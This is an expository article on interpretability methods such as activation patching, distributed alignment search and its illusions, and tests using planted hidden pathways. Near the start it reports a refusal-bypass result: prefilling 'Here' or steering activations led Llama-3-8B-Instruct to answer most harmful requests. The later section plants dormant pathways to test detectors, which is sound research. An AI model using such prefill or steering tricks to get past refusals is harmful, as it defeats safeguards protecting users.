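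Some evidence suggests that ordinary steering isn't very close to what prompts do. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats the effect of an instruction in the prompt as a form of steering and tries to reproduce it by changing the activations. Popular steering methods did not reproduce it faithfully. Adjusting the strength of the steering vector for each token worked better, although a single direction could not capture more complex instructions.

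Mishra and colleagues warn against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that a user could achieve the same thing with a prompt. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is about matching activations, and an attacker needs only a similar output. In their own experiments, forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answer with "Here" raised the share of 572 harmful requests that it did not refuse from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. For a version trained to resist attacks, the share stayed at 0% with "Here" but rose to 91.0% under steering. Only experiments on the particular model can show whether text will work as well as steering. These figures are rough because the researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases.

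### What should an explanation cover?

If a patch changes an answer through a unit that is silent on every natural input, one could argue that the result is as good as any other evidence about the network. The network is a function with a definite output for every set of activations, and the silent unit is part of it. On an interventionist view of causation, a variable causes an outcome if some intervention on it would change the outcome, even if the variable never changes that way on its own.

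The opposing view is that an explanation of a network's behaviour should cover the range in which the network operates, so it need not include what the silent unit would do in a state that never occurs.

Researchers have had much the same argument about feature attribution, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. A common approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that treats the variables as players and averages each one's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. For two variables, the credit for the second is

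φ₂ = ½[v(2) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(1)],

where v gives the expected output when the listed variables have their actual values. To calculate it, one has to decide what values to give the other variables.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both variables are 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. For the input (1, 1), one can fill in the missing variable from cases that match the known one, or draw it independently from the whole data set:

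| Variables with known values | Matching cases | Independent draw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for x₂** | **0.25** | **0** |

Using matching cases gives half of the total credit to a variable that the function ignores, so Janzing and colleagues prefer independent draws. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish them from the real-world properties that the inputs describe. A person's age and date of birth cannot vary independently, but someone can enter an inconsistent pair into a program.

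In the supporting experiments on linear functions, independent draws gave more accurate credits. But the experiments measured accuracy against the function's coefficients, which describe its behavior on all inputs. Someone who cares only about inputs that occur would not accept that standard.

Independent draws create unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) illustrates this with images of handwritten digits that combine pixels from different pictures. It argues that the resulting explanations are often incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive information. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe an earlier demonstration with a model that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. Researchers changed only how the model treated unrealistic inputs, and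 the attribution method then gave that feature no credit.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (the last two also worked on the 2019 paper) propose a compromise that still sets variables independently but discards unrealistic combinations. They report that this method is less sensitive to correlations than methods based on matching cases, and that changing how the model treats unrealistic inputs does not affect it.

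The compromise does not help when two variables are perfectly tied. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, setting x₂ to 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only realistic combination, so x₂ again gets a credit of 0.25. Any method that uses only the outputs for realistic inputs has this problem. The functions f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every realistic input, so the method must assign them the same credits. For the same reason, experiments limited to natural states could not distinguish the small network that outputs a from the one that outputs b.

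Each side therefore has an example in which the other side's method gives a misleading answer. Unrealistic inputs reveal the simple rule in one example and hide a rule that affects real people in the other. Whether they help depends on whether the function follows the same rule outside its normal range, and nobody knows this in advance for a trained network.

### Stimulating brains

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they stimulate neurons with electricity or light. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) compare it to the problem of a Martian trying to understand a clock with a tool that can move any atom. Moving atoms at random would mostly damage the clock. The Martian would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps its atoms in the same arrangement. Jazayeri and Afraz recommend that experimenters likewise try to stay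 close to the brain's natural patterns of activity.

They also accept evidence from outside those patterns. If an unnatural stimulus changes behaviour in a specific, predicted way, the stimulated neurons probably matter for that behaviour. Such a result may even be more informative than one from a natural pattern, because it suggests that the unnatural aspects of the stimulus were irrelevant. Electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes. Strong stimulation also makes animals turn their eyes toward the flash's apparent location, so that response doesn't require a fully natural pattern.

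A lack of effect is harder to interpret. If a natural pattern has no effect, either the neurons don't drive the behaviour or the experimenter needs to change other neurons as well. If an unnatural pattern has no effect, it may have missed the signal the neurons normally carry. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore consider such null results among the least informative.

Unnatural stimulation can also have strange effects. In one experiment, researchers stimulated single light-sensitive cells in people's eyes, something natural light is too coarse to do. The participants reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. If scientists had begun with this experiment, they might have drawn odd conclusions about ordinary colour vision.

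An experiment can't isolate one part of the brain while keeping the whole brain's activity natural. As Jazayeri and Afraz acknowledge, giving a group of neurons a natural pattern while leaving the rest alone usually breaks the group's normal relationship with the rest. The same is true when researchers patch only part of a neural network.

An artificial change at one point in a network can also lead to natural activity elsewhere. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* describes a model in which regular pulses to some neurons need not produce a regular rhythm in the network, because the other neurons adjust. In an artificial neural network, researchers can check directly whether this has happened by recording the later layers, but neuroscientists rarely know the full state that their stimulation has produced.

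### A pathway or the pathway

In slides for *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues contrast two claims a researcher might make after a successful intervention: "We have found a computational pathway that does X" and "We have found the computational pathway that does X". The first can be true even if the pathway is silent on ordinary inputs, but the second would then be false, because it means that the network normally uses this pathway. They argue that researchers must decide which claims matter before they can list all harmless departures from natural states.

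This resolves much of the disagreement. In the ReLU example, adding δ makes the network choose A, and u₃ can cause this choice, but the network does not use u₃ to identify its natural A states. Similarly, the formula y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ depends on h₂, but h₂ has no net effect on y for natural inputs because h₁ always cancels it.

Grant and colleagues go further and say that any departure outside the null space is potentially harmful. That is true, but not every such experiment should be discarded. In the small network that outputs a, patching a and b separately created unreachable states, but the result is still evidence about the natural mechanism because the same connection produces the effect in ordinary runs. In the ReLU example, the change in case 2 has similar support, unlike the change in case 1, because it goes through u₁ in the same way as a natural A state.

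For other claims, it doesn't matter whether the network ever enters the state without intervention. If a company steers its chatbot while customers are using it, the chatbot operates in the steered states, so experiments in those states are direct evidence about how it will behave, whether or not any prompt could produce the same states.

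## Learned directions that change the output more than the network does

A network may spread a property such as plurality over hundreds of activations that also encode other things, rather than keep it in one neuron or attention head. If so, no set of whole activations is the right one to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which combination of activations to patch. But patching a learned combination can change the output even in places where the network itself makes little or no use of that combination.

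### How DAS works

Suppose the sum of two activations encodes plurality and their difference encodes something else. The activations are (1, 3) in the base run and (4, 2) in the source run. Copying only the first activation gives (4, 3), whose sum of 7 matches neither run. DAS rotates the axes so that one new coordinate measures the sum and the other measures the difference. It then takes the sum from the source, keeps the difference from the base, and rotates back. The result is (2, 4), which has the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference of −2.

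For a single direction d, a list of weights with length 1, the patched state is

h′ = h_b + [d · (h_s − h_b)] d,

where h_b and h_s are the base and source states and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the example, d is (1/√2, 1/√2). To patch a larger subspace, the experimenter does the same for several directions at right angles to one another.

To learn d, DAS needs a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. The shapes network answers True when both pairs match or neither does, and the hypothesised algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair matches. For the base input (circle, circle, square, triangle) and the source input (circle, square, triangle, triangle), the right answer is False. But if the algorithm runs on the base input with the first-pair variable taken from the source, it treats neither pair as matching and outputs True.

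DAS patches the network in the same way and computes the loss

−log p(the algorithm's output | the patched run).

Training adjusts the rotation to lower this loss over many pairs of inputs, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of directions beforehand. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patched runs on new pairs in which the network's most probable output is the one the algorithm predicts.

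The pair of shapes above is a demanding test because neither run outputs True by itself. Many tests on language models are easier to pass. If the variable is the subject's number, the algorithm usually predicts the verb that the source sentence would get anyway, so any patch that pushes the output far enough toward that verb passes. The loss depends only on the output, so training keeps whatever direction produces that verb.

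DAS also tests fewer interventions than the strictest version of causal abstraction requires, which is that the network and the algorithm agree under every matching intervention. DAS tries only what *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls input-restricted interventions, in which each inserted value comes from running the network on some input, possibly with other patches of this kind. These interventions exclude arbitrary values, but they can still put the network in a state that no input produces.

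### A mixture of two idle units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a three-unit network in which this goes wrong. The network takes a number x and should output the same number. Its hidden units and output are

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The unit h₃ does all the work. The unit h₁ also holds x, but it is *disconnected*, since the output ignores it. The unit h₂ is *dormant*: it could affect the output, but it is always 0. Here is what happens when x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run:

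| What the experimenter patches | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ and h₂ in full doesn't change the output, while patching an equal mixture of them works as well as patching h₃. The runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the formula for h′ adds half of that difference to each unit in the mixture. This raises h₂ to 2, a value it never reaches without the patch, and the output rises by 4. An experimenter who sees only the output would conclude that the network stores x in the mixture.

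Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the name-completion task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Between them lies the layer-8 MLP, a block that processes each token separately and that the published circuit leaves out. The researchers patched between prompts that begin with "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". The right answer is the same for both, but a patch that carries over the wrong position should make the model favour the repeated name. They measured how much of the right name's lead disappeared, so a value above 100% means that the wrong name moved ahead:

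| What they patched at the last token | Lead removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A DAS direction in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying all of the MLP block's activations from one run into the other slightly helped the right name, but copying them along a single direction removed nearly half of its lead. The block has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space cannot affect anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions cut the effect by more than two thirds, because that part supplied most of the difference between the two runs. If the direction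 normally carried the signal, removing that part should have made no difference.

They prefer this account to another that fits the same results, in which the block contains two channels for the name order that normally cancel. Their arguments suggest that almost every MLP block between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a direction, and they find it implausible that so many blocks would have channels that cancel exactly. They also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. This may explain why researchers could change a stored fact in earlier work by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

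Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet this technical definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

The three-unit network itself supports their first point. Along the mixture, the hidden state has the value x/√2, and the output gives that direction a weight of √2, so this direction alone contributes

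(x/√2) × √2 = x.

The directions at right angles to the mixture contribute nothing in total, so rotating the axes lets us describe the same network as one in which the mixture carries x and the other two directions are disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Calling h₃ the real channel assumes that the original units have some special status.

In GPT-2, though, the MLP block is a separate component, and a rotation that made its DAS direction look normal would have to mix the block's activations with those outside it. Patching the whole block also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and it suggests that the block does little for this task in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That fairly describes what the block *could*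 do, but it doesn't establish how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence.

The two sides hold similar views. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) take the cautious view that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the unmodified computation takes further evidence.

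### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

DAS uses a rotation to turn activations into new variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, called an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, without a limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as with text.
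- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem doesn't require the network to work like the algorithm. Roughly, it holds because every input produces a distinct state, so the map can treat each one separately. Restricting the values to those that inputs produce doesn't prevent this, because it leaves only countably many mixtures, and the map can send each one to a state that happens to give the output the algorithm predicts.

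Such a map is little more than an enormous lookup table, and the paper describes this as extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't show that the map could be learned from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. An obvious objection, then, is that the theorem has little to do with practice.

The paper's experiments weaken that reply. They used a reversible neural network instead of the rotation, trained as in DAS and tested on new pairs. The hypothesised algorithm for name completion had one variable, the order of the names. On untrained Pythia models with random weights, the reversible networks reached 100% accuracy at every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These Pythia models can't complete the sentences, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

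This is possible because even a random network passes information about its input forward. A flexible map can compute the order of the names from that information and then output a state that produces the desired answer, so the score depends more on the map than on the model.

Flexible maps sometimes fail. In the shapes task, one proposed algorithm, which stores the first shape, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps lacked the capacity for this algorithm.

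For the 410-million-parameter Pythia, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only late in training, roughly in step with the model's own performance. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. More flexible maps also removed apparent evidence about where the shapes network stored its variables. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was high in every layer with the more flexible ones.

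One could therefore allow only linear maps, and the theorem would no longer apply. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Researchers who train classifiers to read properties from activations have had the same problem for years. A powerful enough classifier can learn the property by itself, and they never agreed on how powerful a classifier should be.

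A high score also doesn't rule out other explanations. The paper cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues which showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. Sometimes these algorithms are compatible. The shapes network fits an algorithm that checks both pairs separately, and it also fits one that checks only the first pair separately and does the rest in a single step. Both can be true because the second is a less detailed version of the first. It is a bigger problem when two explanations put the same variable in different places. In the three-unit network, h₃ and the mixture both score 100% as the location of x, and further patches along those two directions would not favour either one.

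### Gender that controls verbs

Four of the same researchers later showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that linear maps can also produce false explanations. They describe a map that joins two unrelated directions. The first separates the inputs by a property, such as whether the subject is masculine or feminine. Moving the state along the second changes an output, such as whether the verb is singular or plural. A patch can use a difference along the first direction to move the state along the second, so that gender appears to control the verb's number.

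A rotation uses the same direction d to compare the two runs and to change the state. A general linear map can use two:

h′ = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w.

The direction r measures the difference between the runs, and the patch moves the state along the direction w. The only constraint on the two directions is r · w = 1.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The second is −1 in all these sentences, because their subjects are singular, and the model chooses a plural verb if it rises above zero. The base sentence is about a man, so its state is (−1, −1), and the source sentence is about a woman, so its state is (1, −1). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), the patched state is

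(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 3),

and the verb becomes plural. The reverse patch gives (−1, −5), so the verb stays singular, and a patch between two men changes nothing. The imaginary rule that women take plural verbs passes every test.

A rotation that mixes the two coordinates equally only reaches (0, 0), which is on the boundary, because it cannot amplify the push. But if the first coordinate were −3 for men and 3 for women, the same rotation would reach (0, 2) and make the verb plural. This matches the paper's general results. For linear maps, the two groups must be far enough apart, relative to the variation within each group, that patches between groups cross the boundary and patches within a group don't. For rotations, the separation between groups must also be larger than the distance the state must move.

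The idea resembles the mixture of a disconnected unit and a dormant one, but it covers more cases. The direction that detects gender can have uses elsewhere in the model, and the direction that changes the verb can be one the model normally uses for agreement. The patched state might even be close to states that other inputs produce.

Sutter and colleagues tried to find the gender rule in real models. They used maps that rotate the state and then apply a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, training on 400 pairs of sentences and testing on 50 others. In Pythia-1B, these maps worked well across layers, and more consistently than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best patch using these maps typically multiplied the odds of the verb the rule calls for by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did as well as the new map, multiplying the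 odds by about 13. The researchers don't know whether this means ordinary DAS finds parasite features in that model.

As they point out, no one would be fooled by this example. The proposed algorithm gives the wrong output on ordinary sentences, so an input edit is enough to refute it. Changing "The man next to the counter" to "The woman next to the counter" doesn't make a competent model continue with "are".

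Their other experiment is more worrying, because the proposed algorithm gives the right outputs. MIB suggests that a model might add two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. If so, patching the carry variable from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, yet rotations had failed to find such a variable in it, while the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

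Sutter and colleagues then removed the two coordinates they had found with the map. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates instead left it at 99.12% on average. The model apparently adds almost as well without its supposed carry variable. They note that later layers might have compensated, so this test isn't conclusive.

Stronger evidence comes from a control experiment that kept the same inputs but trained the maps to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked in at least 96.6% of cases. It makes no sense for a carry to add 7 to a sum, yet the method finds that variable too. Another control used whether a sentence was about food or entertainment to switch the model's judgment of its sentiment, even though only the adjectives should matter. The patch made the chosen judgment about 37 times as likely relative to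 the other.

These controls show that this search would have given a positive result whether or not Llama has a carry variable. They don't prove that it lacks one, and Sutter and colleagues allow that it may store one non-linearly. A defender of DAS could add that the ordinary method, with rotations, did not find the carry variable, so the extra flexibility caused the problem in this case.

One weakness of the idea is that a parasite feature has to join two "causally independent" directions, but the paper doesn't formally define independence for a neural network. It gives only sufficient conditions: the two properties are plainly unrelated, as gender and verb number are in English, or moving along one direction leaves the effect of the other unchanged. For a plausible variable such as the carry, someone has to judge whether the directions are independent.

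### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose copying the entire state at the same place and measuring how much the output changes, which requires no such judgment. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. At a complete cut, this effect equals the total effect T of changing the input.

The result behind this check takes only a few lines. Let z be the model's preference for the source answer, measured in log-odds, and let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two states. Let w be the gradient of z, which tells how fast z rises as each activation increases. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, adding a vector v to the state changes z by w · v. Copying the whole state adds Δ, so its effect is

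G = w · Δ.

Patching along a single direction d adds only the part of Δ along d, so its effect is

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

Now split the whole space into directions d₁ to dₙ at right angles to one another. The parts of Δ along these directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ) = G.

Rearranging gives

e(d₁) − G = −[e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ)].

A part therefore changes the output more than the whole exactly when the remaining parts, taken together, push the output back.

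Their two-dimensional example shows how this can happen without any opposing mechanism. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so only the first activation differs between the runs. Copying the whole state changes z by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and changes z by 1.207. The extra effect comes from moving the second activation, which is the same in both runs. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207 only because it moves the second activation back to where it was.

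If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. At 45 degrees, this is 1.207. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.3. When the angle is exactly 90 degrees, copying the whole state has no effect but some direction still does, which is the situation that Makelov and colleagues describe.

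One example of the problem uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". At the last state before the output, copying the whole state from the negative version of the review has exactly the effect T, while patching along a direction learned by DAS has an effect of 2.98T. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state has an effect of only about 0.1T, but patching along the DAS direction has an effect of 0.86T. Most of the 0.86T comes from later attention heads attending more to "cherished" than they otherwise would. With attention held at its base-run values, the effect of patching along the direction falls to 0.09T.

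Directions learned by DAS usually change the output more than the network does. Across 14 models and 90 tasks, their effect exceeded the total effect at the last state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Inside six of the smaller models, it exceeded the effect of patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had a significant positive effect, while copying the whole state had none even in the most favourable context. Those effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04T.

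Interchange intervention accuracy often fails to show that a learned direction changes the output more than the network does. It depends only on which answer is most likely after the patch, so two patches that produce the right answer on every test get the same score, even if one changes the log-odds three times as much as the other.

A published result from Tigges and colleagues doesn't show that a single sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B reliably recovers more of the effect than copying the whole state. They reported that the direction recovered 109.8%. They patched it at every position in a layer, which is a complete cut, so copying the whole state recovers exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

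### Changing only the objective

The usual loss in DAS is cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS from the same starting directions with an objective that, for each pair, trains the patch to have the same effect as changing the input. At the last state, the median effect with cross-entropy was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. With the new objective, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

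Inside the network, how far DAS overshoots whole-state patching depends on the target. When the target was T at a location that normally carries only part of the effect, DAS still overshot by about as much as it did with cross-entropy. It came close to whole-state patching when the target was instead the effect of patching the whole state at that location.

This is good evidence that the objective causes most of the excess. But the new directions were trained to match the target, so matching it doesn't show that they are the right ones. A direction can have an effect of the right size and still mix unrelated parts of the state.

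The same comparison changes the meaning of the well-known CausalGym ranking. The benchmark compares seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how much their patches change the log-odds, and DAS ranks first. Its typical score is two to three times that of whole-state patching, which is odd if the goal is to find what the network does, because DAS patches only part of the state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that a bug in the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, affecting 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. After they fixed the bug and retrained DAS, it still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 affected tasks at the five model sizes they tried. Simpler methods, such as taking the difference between average activations,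 rose to about the level of whole-state patching. Those methods don't train on the effect of the patch, so they aren't optimized to exceed that level.

As a safeguard, CausalGym also trains each method on a control task with arbitrary labels and subtracts that score from the score on the original task. By this measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the typical task, except in the two smallest models. Some of the benchmark's conclusions also hold in the reanalysis. CausalGym traced how information about words such as "no" moves through Pythia-1B to the point where the model predicts words such as "ever", and whole-state patching shows the same path. But DAS also found effects at the original word in layers where copying the whole state did almost nothing, and those effects appear to be products of the method.

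### What to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the learned effect with a baseline, which is the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger. They say researchers should report the learned effect as a multiple of this baseline and attribute anything above 1 to the training objective. If patching the whole state has no measurable positive effect, researchers shouldn't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. These checks take at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

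For the movie review, the results look like this, with effects as multiples of T:

| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Share removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

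The whole-state effect is larger for "sweet" in layer 8 than for "cherished" in layer 10, but someone who saw only the learned effects would think "cherished" mattered more.

Whole-state patching is a suitable comparison only when the goal is to produce the source input's own answer, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. With the two sets of shapes, copying the whole state gives False, while correctly patching the first-pair variable gives True, so a real variable would appear to have too large an effect. A similar problem arises with MIB's facts about cities, where a patch should change one fact and leave the others alone. Copying the whole state changes them all, so it fails completely.

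An effect of normal size doesn't guarantee a normal mechanism either. In the three-unit network, the mixture of the disconnected and dormant units has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass a test that compares their effects. Conversely, in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues' direction in the state after layer 8 removed more of the right name's lead than the whole state did (140.7% compared with 123.6%), but they examined how the direction worked inside the model and concluded that it was faithful to the model's computation. The excess is a reason to discount the size of the effect, but the direction may still be the right one.

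## Can a right answer reached by the wrong mechanism be detected?

A patch may work through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use, even if its effect is no larger than that of patching the whole state. To find out whether any test can detect such a patch, researchers need cases where they already know how the patch works.

### Networks with a known answer

In a real model, researchers can record everything that happens in a patched run, but they have no list of the model's normal mechanisms to compare it with. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that nobody knows the true circuit of a real model, so faithfulness scores are only proxies. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise finds no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

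One way around this is to build a network from a program. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what each part does. InterpBench trains a second network to perform the same computation with weights more like an ordinary model's. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 circuits of this kind, with 163 components whose roles are documented.

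Korznikov and colleagues object that models built for hand-crafted tasks don't process natural language. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. The block's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, so they could check whether other tools recover those vectors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a sparse autoencoder averaged 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, averaged 0.709. Knowing the units didn't reveal the mechanisms, so to find the circuit behind a particular prediction, they still had to ablate neurons, as in any other model.

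Researchers can also plant a mechanism themselves. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) tests whether patching can find planted attention heads. The score is the number of heads in both the selected and planted sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. Patching scored 0.90 in two settings and 0.80 in the hardest. Ranking heads by how much their weights had changed scored 1.00 in the first two settings but 0.48 in the hardest. The test doesn't establish whether a patch at the right heads works in the normal way.

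### Planting a hidden pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four trained language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

Each planted unit computes

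a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP block at the last token, u is a direction, and b is slightly more than the highest value that u · x reaches on any benchmark prompt. Suppose the highest value is 3 and b is 3.2. The unit is then 0 on every benchmark prompt, but a patch that pushes u · x to 4 gives it an activation of 0.8. The model's answers to the benchmark prompts therefore stay the same, although some other text might activate the unit.

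Each modified model received 24 such units. For half of them, natural activations vary a lot along the direction u, so a patch can activate the unit by going too far along it. For the other half, natural activations hardly vary along u. Some units push toward the answer that normally goes with their direction, so their effect matches what the experimenter expects, and others push at random.

The pathways come in four families:

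| Family | What the pathway drives | What is unnatural when it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The output, through new units | Units that are normally 0 become active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | The neuron can leave its usual range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of the neurons can leave their usual ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its usual range | Only the combination of values |

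The known answer comes from running each intervention twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. If a patch produces the intended answer only with the pathways on, it is a *wrong-mechanism success*. Liu and Chen also use a looser label, *pathway-dominated*, when the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the two answers. For example, if the chosen answer leads by 4 points with the pathways on and by 1 with them off, the pathways supply 3 of the 4 points. The intervention is therefore pathway-dominated, but it is not a wrong-mechanism success because the answer is the same in both runs.

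Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, location, pathway and random seed, including some without planted pathways. The interventions included copying the whole state at one token, adding mean-difference vectors at various strengths, and several versions of distributed alignment search (DAS).

They scored each detection method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to give genuine successes the higher suspicion scores.

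### Distance from natural activations

An obvious test is to measure how far the patched state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states (local PCA). On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and pathway family. On verb agreement, they scored between 0.20 and 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen, and between 0.47 and 0.62 in the two Pythia models.

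Patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often stayed closer to natural states than those that succeeded through the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a patch without such a pathway often has to move the state further. One could reverse the test and distrust patches that stay close to natural states, but this would fail in the Pythia models, where greater distance was sometimes weak evidence of a wrong mechanism.

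The local-PCA distance gives some information about which interventions are pathway-dominated when failed interventions are included. In Liu and Chen's analysis of this full set, it scored between 0.53 and 0.84. But researchers usually draw conclusions from patches that worked, and for those the distance is a poor guide.

Two more elaborate measures were inconsistent. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. An algorithm from Grant and colleagues isolates the unnatural part of a patched state, adds it to natural states, and checks whether the network's outputs change. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

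Researchers already defend their results by measuring how far their interventions move activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched and steered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and lengths within the natural range. It also reports that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several token positions but had the relevant effect at only one. This is good evidence against general disruption of the model, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that responds to that one position.

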